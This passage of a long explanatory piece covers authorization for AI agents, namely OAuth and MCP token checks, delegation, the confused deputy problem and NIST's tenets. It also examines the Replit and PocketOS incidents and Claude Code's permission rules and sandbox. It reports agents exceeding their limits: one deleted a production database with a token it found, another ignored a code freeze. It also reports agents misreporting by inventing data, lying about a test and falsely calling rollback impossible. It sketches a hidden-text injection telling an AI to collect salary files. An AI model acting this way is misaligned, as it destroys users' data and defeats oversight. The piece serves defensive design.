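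The `act` claim is also useful for auditing only if the file store logs it. Much existing software logs only the user, because for years the user was the only party worth logging. If the manager has given the assistant her password, the assistant can sign in as her and get a token with no `act` claim. People commonly give agents their personal and work credentials this way, according to NIST's post.

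### The file store's checks

The assistant now repeats its request with the token attached. The file store should make six checks before it returns the deck.

| Check | What passes in this case | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The authorization server's public key confirms that nobody has altered the claims | Error 401 |
| Issuer | The file store trusts login.example.com | Error 401 |
| Audience | The token names this file store | Error 401 |
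| Expiry | It is not yet 09:10 | Error 401 |
| Scope | `files:read` covers reading | Error 403, with the name of the missing scope |
| Rule for the document | The manager may read this deck, and company policy lets her assistant open it | Refusal under the file store's own rules |

Dissanayaka stresses the audience check most. Suppose a criminal has taken over a calendar service that the assistant also uses and that trusts the same authorization server. Without the check, the criminal could take the token that the assistant sends to the calendar and present it to the file store. MCP therefore requires the assistant to name the target server when it asks for a token, and every server to reject tokens meant for other servers.

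The first five checks have the same result for every file in the store. Only the last check depends on which document the assistant requests, and MCP leaves it to whoever runs the server. A developer who followed the specification but checked nothing after the scope would build a file store that gives any employee's assistant any document. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation also requires the server to repeat the checks on every call.

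None of the checks establishes that the party presenting the token is the one that received it. This is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. Its ten-minute life limits how long a thief can use it. NIST's post also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which the client signs each request with a private key that it never sends. Short lifetimes can be misleading, though, because authorization servers often also issue a refresh token, which the client uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the consultancy KloudStax, warns in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that a refresh token stored beside the access token is a long-lived secret.

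### Asking for more scope

Suppose the assistant reads the deck and then tries to save a summary in the same folder. Its token covers only reading, so the file store returns error 403 and names `files:write` as the missing scope. The assistant can then start a step-up request, which sends the manager back to the authorization server to consent to the wider access.

The specification tells the assistant to request the new scope together with those it had requested before:

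$$S_{\text{new}} = S_{\text{requested before}} \cup S_{\text{missing}}$$

Otherwise it might lose read access when it gains write access. The assistant should also stop trying after a few failed attempts.

Step-up requests are useful for an audit trail because each one creates a dated record of when the agent's authority grew and who agreed to it. But the formula only adds scopes. The assistant no longer needs `files:write` after saving its summary, yet it keeps that scope unless the client requests less next time or the authorization server grants less. After a month of varied errands, the assistant could hold nearly every scope the file store offers, with the manager having agreed to each for a sensible reason.

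### Effective permission, and why it must shrink

What the assistant can properly do at any moment is the overlap of three sets:

$$E = U \cap G \cap C$$

Here $U$ is what the manager may do, $G$ is what she has granted to the assistant, and $C$ is what company policy allows the assistant to do. Each set consists of pairs of an operation and a resource, such as (read, `board/q3-deck`). Suppose the manager can read and edit the board, sales and personnel folders. She grants the assistant read access to all three, but company policy keeps agents out of personnel files. The assistant can then read the board and sales folders and do nothing else. Thakker recommends the same rule for agents that do a task for one person. Such an agent should have its own identity, carry the person's identity with each request, and do only what both the person and the agent may do.

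He treats agents that work for the whole business differently. An agent that sorts customer support tickets doesn't work for any one employee, so there is no $U$ to intersect with. It runs under its own identity and can read the queue but change only labels and routing. Only its grant and the company's policy limit what it can do.

Now suppose the assistant hands the deck to a second agent that writes summaries. The summary agent needs to read one file for perhaps two minutes. If $G_1$ is the assistant's grant and $G_2$ is the summary agent's, then

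$$G_2 \subseteq G_1, \qquad E_2 = U \cap C_2 \cap G_1 \cap G_2$$

where $C_2$ is company policy for the summary agent. Time has to shrink along with scope. If the second token outlasted the first, the summary agent could go on reading after the assistant's own access had ended.

Token exchange can put this into practice. The assistant sends its token to the authorization server and asks for a new one for the summary agent. The new token keeps the manager as its subject and nests one actor inside another:

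```json
{
  "sub": "manager-1042",
  "aud": "https://files.example.com/mcp",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "summary-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "report-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The outer actor is the agent now doing the work, and the inner actor is the agent that delegated it. An auditor can read the whole chain from this token. The file store should base its access decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor, because earlier actors are informational only under RFC 8693.

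This sample is also flawed because its scope is still `files:read`, which lets the summary agent read as much as the assistant could, although it needs only one file. RFC 8693 does not require the new token to be narrower than the old one. The file store can't correct this either, because it receives only the new token and can't compare it with $G_1$. The authorization server therefore has to enforce the narrowing during the exchange. NIST's post mentions a specification in development, Transaction Tokens, that would carry the details of the original authorization down a chain of people and agents so that each step can narrow it.

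### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes another way authority can be misused. A company that sold time on shared computers had a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept statistics on its own use. Users could also name a file for its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

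The compiler was a deputy with authority from two sources, its own permission to write statistics and the user's permission to write output. When it opened a file, it could not specify which permission it was using. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there and correctly found that it could.

The same mistake can happen at the file store. Suppose it fetches documents from a storage service with a credential that opens every file in the company. If it does not check the manager's own rights, it will fetch the chief executive's contract for anyone who asks. The storage service's log will record an ordinary request from the file store.

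MCP forbids the file store from forwarding the manager's token to the storage service, even though this would let the storage service check her rights itself. If the file store calls another service, it must use a separate token for that service. If servers accepted forwarded tokens, each server in a chain would hold a credential that worked at the others, and an attacker who broke into the weakest server could use its credential at all the others. Dissanayaka describes the ban as the direct defence against the confused deputy.

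The ban on forwarding tokens only partly addresses the confused deputy problem, because Hardy's compiler misused its own authority rather than someone else's credential. If the file store's separate token represents only the file store, the storage service can't determine what the manager may read and must rely on the file store's check. A token exchange would be better because the new token would name the storage service as its audience, the manager as its subject, and the file store as the current actor, with the assistant nested inside the actor claim. The storage service could then apply the manager's rights and log the manager, the file store, and the assistant. MCP requires a separate token but does not require it to take this form.

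MCP's security rules specifically address another version of the problem, involving proxies. Suppose a proxy connects many assistants to an outside service under one fixed identifier. The manager once approved the proxy, and her browser holds a cookie that records her approval. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and sends her a link. When she opens it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips its consent page. The proxy then sends the resulting code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. The manager consented to the proxy but not to the attacker's client, so MCP requires such proxies to ask for consent separately for each newly registered client.

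Companies also use proxies to keep passwords and keys away from agents. The proxy attaches the credential after the request leaves the agent, so the agent can't leak it. Thakker recommends this arrangement but calls a proxy that attaches credentials to any request "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". The proxy needs to identify the agent making each request and check where that agent is allowed to send requests. If it uses one shared credential for all agents, they look the same in the outside service's log.

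### When the protocol's checks do not apply

Authorization is optional in MCP, so a developer can build a server that follows the protocol and lets anyone use its tools. The download figure for MCP's software kits therefore doesn't show how many agents go through the steps above.

The steps also don't apply to local servers, which the assistant starts as programs on the manager's computer. They exchange messages with the assistant through standard input and output (STDIO), a basic channel between programs. The specification says that local servers should not follow its authorization flow and should take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings a program receives when it starts.

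If the file store's connector ran this way, the manager would probably have pasted a key into a settings file months earlier. The assistant would not open a consent page or request a scope. It would send the file store the key, and if the key belonged to the manager's account, the request would be logged under her name. NIST's post raises the same concern about agents that run under a local user account, because they can impersonate the user and reach whatever the user can. It adds that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs.

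A careful company can avoid much of this. It can give the agent its own short-lived credential that covers one folder, store that credential in the environment, and run the agent in a sandbox that restricts its file and network access. But the company has to design that arrangement itself, whereas a remote server that follows the specification gets much of it from the protocol.

### Credentials made for agents

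*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes credentials that describe the agent more fully than a name in an `act` claim can. It would add two tokens to OAuth and OpenID Connect, the related standard for signing in. The user would keep an ordinary identity token from a sign-in provider. An agent-ID token would identify the agent and give details such as its capabilities and limits. A delegation token would link the user's identity token to the agent-ID token and state what the user authorizes the agent to do, under what conditions and for how long.

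With these, the file store could verify that a request comes from an AI agent, which agent it is, and which person it is acting for. That would help most when the service belongs to another company, which couldn't look up "report-assistant" in a staff directory. South and colleagues also discuss how to turn a user's plain-language instructions into precise access rules that a machine can enforce. A language model could draft the rules for a person to review. The manager's grant would then be closer to what she had asked for, but if she approved a draft without noticing a mistake, the mistake would carry over into the permissions she granted.

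In February 2026, a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper mostly asked questions. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that these included whether an agent should have a lasting identity or one tied to a single task, and how a company should issue, update and revoke the agent's credentials. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project left out agents from untrusted outside sources, over which a company has the least control.

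NIST received around 650 replies by email, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, told a conference that respondents disagreed about whether to adapt current standards or replace them, and that more of them favoured adapting. NIST's August post also favours adapting them. One commenter beneath it, from a company called Hushmesh, objected that an agent inherits all the hidden dependencies of the organisation that runs it, such as its administrators and key management. When agents from several organisations work together, each organisation has to trust the others' arrangements without being able to inspect them. Hushmesh sells an alternative, but the `act` claim does illustrate its point, because the file store relies entirely on the authorization server to identify which agent is acting.

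On 27 October 2026 NIST followed up with ten tenets, introduced in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series. The left-hand column below follows the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, and the right-hand column applies the tenets to the manager's request.

| What the tenets call for | In the request for the board deck |
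|---|---|
| Each agent has an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for | The `act` claim provides this if the company adds it |
| Others can trace the agent to whoever launched it | The token names the manager, but the company needs its own record of who started the assistant |
| Access is minimal | `files:read` is wider than the task |
| Access is temporary and revocable | The token expires after ten minutes, but it may go on working until then even if the manager withdraws her consent |
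| People become involved when the stakes rise | The manager consents at the start and at each step-up |
| What the agent may do is separate from what it decides to try | The file store makes its checks outside the language model |
| Access decisions are deterministic | The same token and the same rules give the same answer every time |
| A tamper-evident trail, which the agent cannot alter, records its actions | MCP's authorization rules do not supply one |

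NIST intends companies to combine the tenets. Stopping a confused deputy, for example, requires delegation, least privilege, the separation of policy from the agent's choices, and deterministic decisions. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and says its project will try to address the shortfalls. NIST also plans to publish a practice guide with working examples built from commercially available products.

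### A valid token for an unwanted act

Suppose the board deck contains a line of hidden text instructing any AI that reads it to also collect the company's salary files. The manager has the right to read those files, and `files:read` covers them. If the company has no rule that bars agents from reading salary files, the request passes all six checks. The log will accurately record that the assistant read the files on the manager's authority.

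Many people in the field make this objection, including some who build the systems. Dissanayaka notes that a user consents once under OAuth, but the agent may then make hundreds of calls the user never pictured. She says OAuth can confirm that a grant is valid, but not that the agent had a good reason to use it. Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity company iProov, raised the same problem at the conference where Galluzzo spoke, saying that an agent may prove it has authenticated with a valid passkey when nobody has verified the specific action it is about to take. A reader of NIST's August post argued that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there.

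The objection is correct about what a token proves, but an employee's login has the same limitation. Companies have for decades compensated with training, supervision and the threat of dismissal, and most employees would also be suspicious of a slide deck that contained instructions to collect salary files. An agent may not recognize such instructions as suspicious, and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter it. The comparison with employees explains why OAuth wasn't designed to check intentions, but it doesn't make the gap any less serious for agents.

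A better reply is that narrow grants leave less room for unwanted acts. If $W$ is the set of acts the manager would want, the acts that pass every check but that she would not want are $E \setminus W$, where $E$ is the effective permission. A token for the board deck alone makes that set very small, and the hidden text has no effect at the file store. This works well for an errand that the manager can specify in advance, but less well for a request such as "find out why sales fell in the spring", which starts from the kind of incomplete plan that Zhou and Zhang describe. The manager may then grant everything to save herself the trouble of choosing.

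Others would add rules outside the model. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the Technology Policy Institute's review of comments that companies and researchers sent to NIST, lists a deterministic policy layer among the most frequent requests, along with separate identities and narrow credentials for agents. Such a layer might stop an agent that has opened a salary file from sending anything outside the company for the rest of the session. The rule doesn't require working out what the manager wanted, and hidden text can't override it, but someone has to have thought of salary files beforehand.

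Asking the manager each time would establish what she wanted if she read the question. NIST warned in an August post of consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" to keep the work moving. It compared this with attacks in which criminals send login requests to a victim's phone until the victim approves one. If the manager clicks "allow" without reading, the record will show her approval as proof of a decision she didn't really make.

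For agents that change a company's computer systems, Thakker advises separating permission to propose a change from permission to apply it. The agent can write a change and test what it would do, but the change must pass the same review as a human engineer's before the agent can apply it. The review examines the proposed result instead of trying to work out the agent's intention, and it happens at the last point when the change can be stopped without harm. This method suits actions that a company can delay, such as changing a database setting or deleting data. It doesn't help with reading, because a review after the assistant has read the salary files comes too late.

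## Replit and PocketOS: coding agents that deleted production databases

Thakker recommends that when agents alter a company's systems, each change be reviewed before it takes effect. Such a review would probably have prevented two well-known accidents. In July 2025 the agent built into Replit, a website where people create software by describing what they want, deleted a database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. In April 2026 an agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's database, which was hosted by Railway. Both were production databases, which hold the live data an application's users depend on. Programmers normally try out changes in a separate development or staging environment, where a mistake does no harm.

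### Replit: a code freeze that nothing enforced

Lemkin had been building his application with Replit's agent for nine days. According to SaaStr, the agent then deleted a production database holding 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and by SaaStr's count had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. He could only state the freeze in messages to the agent, because Replit's design gave him no way to enforce it.

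The agent could reach the live data because the application used one database for both development and production, which Lemkin had not realised. His warnings made clear what he wanted but did not limit what the agent could do.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post on 20 July (reproduced by LatestLY). He wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. According to NDTV, he also promised a refund and a postmortem. Most of the other details come only from Lemkin. He posted what TechTarget calls apparent screenshots of the chat, but The Stack points out that he did not publish his prompts or the full sequence of events. Outsiders therefore can't check how he worded the warnings or what he asked for just before the deletion.

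The agent had also invented data, but the dates don't fit an attempt to hide the deletion. Gizmodo places the first fake reports and made-up people around the fourth day. On 17 July, Lemkin complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and lying about a unit test, a small program that checks one part of the software. He reported the deletion on 18 July.

For anyone who relies on the records, the invented data may be a worse problem than the deletion. Lemkin could hardly miss an empty database, but made-up people could have gone unnoticed among real ones for months, much as Kerviel's fictitious trades were mixed in with genuine ones. The agent could write to the database and also reported whether the software worked, so Lemkin needed a check outside its control. He could have compared a sample of the records with their original sources, or run the tests on a system the agent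 couldn't edit.

After the deletion, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier saved state was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin posted that the rollback worked, although Fortune (2025) describes him as recovering the data manually. Replit had already documented that a rollback covered database changes.

SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal what it had done, but also says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which is a simpler explanation for the false statement. Either way, the statement might have led Lemkin to give up on data he could still recover.

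A rollback can also affect the evidence. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, it restores the agent's conversation context along with the files and the database. Anyone investigating should therefore copy the conversation before restoring the data, in case the platform keeps no other copy.

Within days Replit announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. According to Replit's current documentation, programs find their database through a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, which points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published application. An agent that ignores an instruction will now usually damage only test data. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the discussion mode would enforce a freeze, since the user has to choose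 it.

### PocketOS: one command and a forgotten token

PocketOS's agent was Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent deleted the production database on Friday 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the deletion on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

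Jer Crane says the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` command for a volume that held the production database.

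Railway gave its account a few days later in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree about the command, but Railway could not see the agent's session, so it could confirm much less about what led up to the command.

| Point | Crane's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| The command | One call to the API, the interface that programs use, deleted the production volume | The same |
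| Source of the token | A file unrelated to the task | The customer's own machine |
| The agent's task | Routine work in staging, interrupted by a credential mismatch | Something unrelated to the database, which the agent was trying to fix |
| Time taken | Nine seconds | No figure |
| The agent's instructions | Rules from both Cursor and PocketOS, which the agent broke | No comment on them |
| The token's powers | Every Railway token has full powers, and nothing warned PocketOS of this | Narrower tokens existed, but Railway's process for creating one did not make the choice obvious |
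| Backups | Deleted with the volume, leaving a copy three months old | Off-site copies survived, although the dashboard made the backups look unavailable |

Both sides are partly right about the token's powers. Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and says a project token can be limited to a single environment. These options limit where a token works, but he doesn't describe a token that can manage domains without also being able to delete storage, except perhaps through OAuth, which Railway provides for outside applications. A token limited to staging would have stopped the agent. But if PocketOS needed to manage the domains of its live services, even a token limited to production might have allowed the deletion.

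Some readers blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. According to ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds*, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." Crane hadn't intended to give it that access, but the agent could read the files on that machine, and one of them contained a token for the entire Railway account. As with O'Hara and the access list, the agent's own permissions looked modest, but it could reach something that extended them.

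Abdelwahab says Railway's API treated the request like one from a command-line tool or an automated deployment script. The token was genuine and belonged to PocketOS's account, so Railway's record of the call could show that the account had deleted its own volume. Showing that the agent had made the call required evidence from PocketOS.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that used PocketOS, and the firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored the three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, which the deletion could not affect. Stripe was still billing recent customers who were missing from the restored database.

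More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest. Railway later recovered it, and Crane announced this himself. As in the Replit case, what the customer first heard about recovery was too pessimistic.

### The missing undo, and what Railway changed

When someone deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before destroying the data and emailed a link that could restore it. The API deleted the volume immediately. This difference made some sense when people used the dashboard and scripts used the API, because a programmer would have decided in advance what a script should delete. An agent also uses the API but decides what to delete as it runs, so its deletions need to be reversible at least as much as a person's do.

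Railway's staff knew about the difference. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer with two conflicting volumes used the same command and deleted the wrong one (antjanlaban, *Postgress volume lost*, 2026). A Railway employee replied that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately" and offered no way to recover the data. The customer described the deletion as an ordinary mistake and did not mention an AI agent.

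After the PocketOS incident, Railway applied the same 48-hour delay to deletions through its API. It also added a delay before deleting backups and promised to make clearer what each token allows. In sungkhum's support thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one user thought the danger was small for anyone who didn't leave a production key in a random file, while another still wanted keys with narrower scopes.

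Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server. The customer signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may use, and the agent gets short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. His claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. PocketOS's agent called the API directly with a token it had found, and the MCP server can't prevent that while the token still works.

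Crane wanted a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. Typing the volume's name, one of his suggestions, would not achieve this because an agent can do it too. A text message to the owner's phone would work better, as long as the agent can't read or answer it.

Even with the delay, a volume deleted on a Friday afternoon would disappear for good on Sunday afternoon, possibly before anyone returned to work. The delay also applies only to whole volumes. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) mentions an agent that dropped 87 tables from a database. Railway's delay would not protect against that kind of deletion, because the volume would still exist.

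*Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a report by meirelon, describes a side effect of the 48-hour delay before deletion. A later customer deleted some volumes, saw them still listed, and kept repeating the command because they thought it had failed. An agent could easily misread the list in the same way and try something more drastic, so the service should mark such volumes as awaiting deletion.

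### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle in its instructions. Crane called this a confession and "the agent on the record, in writing". Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. When asked to score its behaviour on a scale of data catastrophe, it gave itself 95 out of 100. In September 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had apologised after deleting 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

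Some professionals treat these statements as findings. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, cites the PocketOS reply as showing that the agent guessed and bypassed explicit rules. He concludes that access control failed. That conclusion is sound, but the token and the API support it without the agent's reply.

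A language model writes a reply piece by piece, calculating what is likely to follow the text so far. When Crane asked his question, that text would normally have included the agent's rules, the delete command and the result. A remorseful explanation that compares the command with the rules is a likely reply, whatever produced the command. The model has no stored statement of its motive to look up. Some information from its earlier calculations may still influence the reply, and the explanation may be right, but nobody can establish that from the explanation alone.

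Parts of the PocketOS reply can be checked against records. The transcript would show whether anyone asked for a deletion, and the agent's tool log would show whether it had opened Railway's documentation. The sentence about guessing is harder to check because it describes a belief the agent supposedly held before it acted. If the agent wrote out its reasoning before sending the command, that text would be better evidence than the apology. Although also generated, it would have been written before the deletion and before an angry customer asked for an explanation.

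The agent told Lemkin that it had panicked and that rollback was impossible. Lemkin could test the claim about rollback, and it was false. The claim about panic became one of the most quoted details of the story, although nobody could test it.

### Identity, fear and legal liability

Abdelwahab argues that people know why they are running a command and stop to ask for help after a mistake, whereas agents tend to keep going. But people don't always stop, as Kerviel kept going for two and a half years. Employees and agents do differ in other ways that affect which controls a company can rely on.

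An agent's behaviour is less stable than an employee's because it depends on a model, instructions and tools, any of which can change overnight under the same product name. A company that monitors for unusual behaviour may have to relearn what is normal after each update. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point, quoted by ITPro, wants each agent to have its own account, permissions, behavioural baseline and audit trail. That would make actions easier to trace to a particular agent, provided the record also includes the model version and the instructions in force.

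The threat of dismissal or prosecution deters many employees, though it did not deter Leeson or Kerviel. It can't deter an agent in the same way, because an agent has no job or liberty to lose. Lemkin's eleven warnings in capitals were just more text for the model to process. Sanctions still deter the people around the agent, such as an engineer who might leave a token with broad permissions in a file. For the agent itself, the company has to rely more on preventive controls.

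An agent also has no personal financial stake, so controls aimed at personal enrichment matter less. But it can still produce false records to complete its task. Gizmodo reports that Replit's agent created a fake algorithm to make the software appear to work. The usual search for someone who profited would not have found it.

The law puts responsibility on people and firms. In common-law countries, agency law covers one person (the agent) acting for another (the principal). The agent's acts bind the principal if the principal authorised them. They also bind the principal if the principal's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had authority, which lawyers call apparent authority. Employers are also generally liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. But a human agent usually remains liable for his own wrongs, and an employer can sue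 him or report him to the police.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own wrong answer about fares, and ordered the airline to pay the customer.

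PocketOS never authorised the deletion, but the request used PocketOS's token, so Railway had no obvious reason to doubt it. This is close to the situation that the doctrine of apparent authority was meant for. Courts have not settled how far the doctrine applies to autonomous software. Any liability for the deletion would fall on some combination of PocketOS, Anysphere, Anthropic and Railway, depending on their contracts and on who had been careless.

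This weakens controls that rely on personal responsibility, such as a signature certifying that a record is correct. An AI agent also lacks the legal duty a human agent normally has to account to the principal for the money and property they handle. The company should therefore assign that duty to a named employee and record who issued each credential and why.

### Speed, rules and forgotten access

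Controls that find a problem afterwards depend on someone having time to react. Société Générale checked some of Kerviel's entries once a month, which was too slow even for a human trader. The Claude Code agent in Fadilpašić's report deleted about 480 files a second. A rate limit, which caps how many operations a program may perform in a given time, could have reduced that damage considerably. It would not have helped PocketOS, where a single permitted command caused the damage. An undo period helps in both cases. Companies also run many copies of an agent at once, and limits on each copy have the same weakness as limits on each trader.

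An employee who finds a colleague's key in a drawer usually understands that finding it doesn't give him the right to use it. By Crane's account, PocketOS's agent found a token in an unrelated file and treated it as a way to finish its task. Agents can also obey instructions hidden in what they read, as with the board deck, although neither customer reported this. ACS describes a study in which university researchers gave agents access to files and email accounts, and some of the agents disclosed sensitive information or carried out destructive actions. Staff training is a weaker control over agents, so it becomes more important to keep credentials out of any place they can read.

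Rules are easier to deliver to an agent than to an employee, because software can insert the same text at the start of every session. But the agent may still lose them in a long project, where the conversation can outgrow what the model can process at once and the software then has to shorten or drop older messages. That may have happened during Lemkin's 100 hours of work, but he hasn't published enough to tell.

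The agent that deleted PocketOS's production database does not seem to have forgotten its rules, since it quoted them afterwards. One rule prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Most employees would understand that a rule against destroying old code also covers the customer database. The agent made that connection when it apologized for the deletion.

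Written policy is therefore a weaker control for agents, and Crane concludes that such instructions are only advisory. Madden goes further, saying these accidents are failures of the tools and not really of the agents. His company, Prisma, makes database software. *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* introduced a check that detects popular coding agents and makes them get explicit permission before resetting a database. The check works only when the agent uses Prisma's command, so an agent with the database password could delete the data by another route.

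PocketOS's token was also leftover access. When an employee resigns, HR normally has someone close their accounts, but nothing similar happens when a company finishes setting up its web domains and no longer needs a token. Employees often don't know about leftover credentials or never think to try them, whereas an agent can search a whole disk for a usable one in moments. Expiry dates and regular reviews of unused access therefore matter more once a company uses agents.

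Many of the figures on this subject come from companies that sell solutions. ACS cites research by Rubrik, a security vendor, in which 86% of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders expected agents to outpace their organisation's guardrails within a year. Rubrik benefits from that answer, and the figure measures expectations, not how much access goes unused. A company can get a more useful figure by listing its own access tokens with the date and purpose of each one's last use.

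### Testing an agent before and after an accident

Testing improves more than any other control when the worker is an agent instead of a person. A company can put an agent in the same situation repeatedly, with a dummy service in place of the real one, and count how often it deletes something. Société Générale could not repeat 2005 with stricter supervision to see whether Kerviel would still make unauthorized trades.

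The count needs careful reading. If an agent takes a destructive step with probability $p$ each time it meets a certain situation, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent tests is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is about 37%. A thousand tests could easily miss a fault that would cause around 100 deletions in 100,000 real sessions. The tests also have to cover the way the agent is actually used. Crane says that Railway's chief executive first responded to the deletion by saying "We have evals for this" (evals are tests of how AI systems behave). Abdelwahab describes such tests for the agent built into Railway's dashboard, but PocketOS was using Cursor, which called the API directly.

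An investigator can also use repeated runs to answer the question Crane put to the agent. They could recreate the staging task with the same files and the same credential error, run it several hundred times, then run it again with the token removed or a rule reworded. If deletions became much rarer after one of these changes, that would be evidence about the cause. The investigator would need the exact model version, the full instructions and every response the agent received from its tools, so the company has to save these before an accident happens. Even then, the test may become impossible if the provider withdraws the model.

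## Permission prompts, rules and classifiers in coding agents

Coding agents decide their steps as they run, so any check on a command has to happen while they work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often runs on a developer's machine, where it can edit files, use the network and run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Four kinds of control limit what it does: fixed rules, prompts that ask the user for approval, a confined environment called a sandbox, and a classifier, which is a second model that reviews actions in the user's place.

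### The order of the checks

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. It edits the code, then proposes `npm test && git push`, which runs the tests and, if they pass, sends the code to the company's shared repository. The developer's settings allow `npm test` but require a permission prompt for `git push`.

Hooks, which are small programs that users or companies write to inspect proposed actions, run first. According to Anthropic, a hook can refuse a command outright, but a command it approves still has to pass the deny and ask rules.

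Claude Code then checks its deny, ask and allow rules, in that order, and applies the first match. A broad deny rule therefore overrides a narrower allow rule. Anthropic says Claude Code also splits a compound command into its parts. A deny or ask rule takes effect if it matches any part, and the whole command runs without a prompt only if every part could run without one. Here the developer gets a prompt because of `git push`.

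Docker's *Permissions* gives the order in which Docker's agent software checks rules as deny, allow, ask. If a developer allowed all git commands but wanted a prompt before `git push`, Claude Code would prompt, but Docker's agent would push without asking because it checks allow rules before ask rules. A developer who copied these rules from Claude Code to Docker's agent could lose the safeguard without noticing.

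If no rule matches, the permission mode determines how the action is handled. Manual mode prompts the user before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. Auto mode allows some of these actions automatically and sends the rest to the classifier. A third mode bypasses nearly all prompts, although deny rules still apply. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic, recent versions start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan.

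In manual mode, a prompt for `npm test` shows a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command itself. The developer can approve it once, approve it and stop further prompts for commands that begin the same way, switch to auto mode, or refuse. The second choice saves a rule for all later sessions in that repository, so an approval given in March can authorise a command in November. The audit trail therefore needs to show which rule matched, who created it and when.

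Claude Code enforces these rules in ordinary code, so the model can't overlook them the way Replit's agent overlooked the code freeze. But a rule matches the text of a command, and the same program can often be started in other ways. Anthropic warns that a rule is therefore not a security boundary around a program.

Many developers also write security rules in plain English in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the model reads as instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used a classifier to estimate that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of these rules, and a comparison with human judgements suggested that this estimate was too high. For example, permission rules can't enforce a ban on committing passwords to the repository, because they don't examine what a file contains.

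### What a sandbox contains

The sandbox limits what a running command can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes two restrictions that the operating system enforces on the command and any program it starts. The command can change files only in the working directory, and it can connect only to approved internet domains. Both restrictions are necessary because an agent with free network access could send private files out, and one that could change any file might disable the network restriction.

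Because the sandbox limits the damage a command can do, Claude Code can run commands inside it without asking and prompt the user only when a command needs access to something outside it. Anthropic reported 84% fewer prompts in its own use, but gave no sample size.

The agent can still ruin files in the working directory. Approving a domain also allows every kind of request to it, unless the company adds its own rules. If a project uses its hosting company's API, for example, the standard domain check allows both a harmless update and the deletion of a database. Anthropic's web version of Claude Code addresses this for git by keeping the developer's git credentials outside the sandbox. A proxy checks details such as the destination branch before it attaches the credentials.

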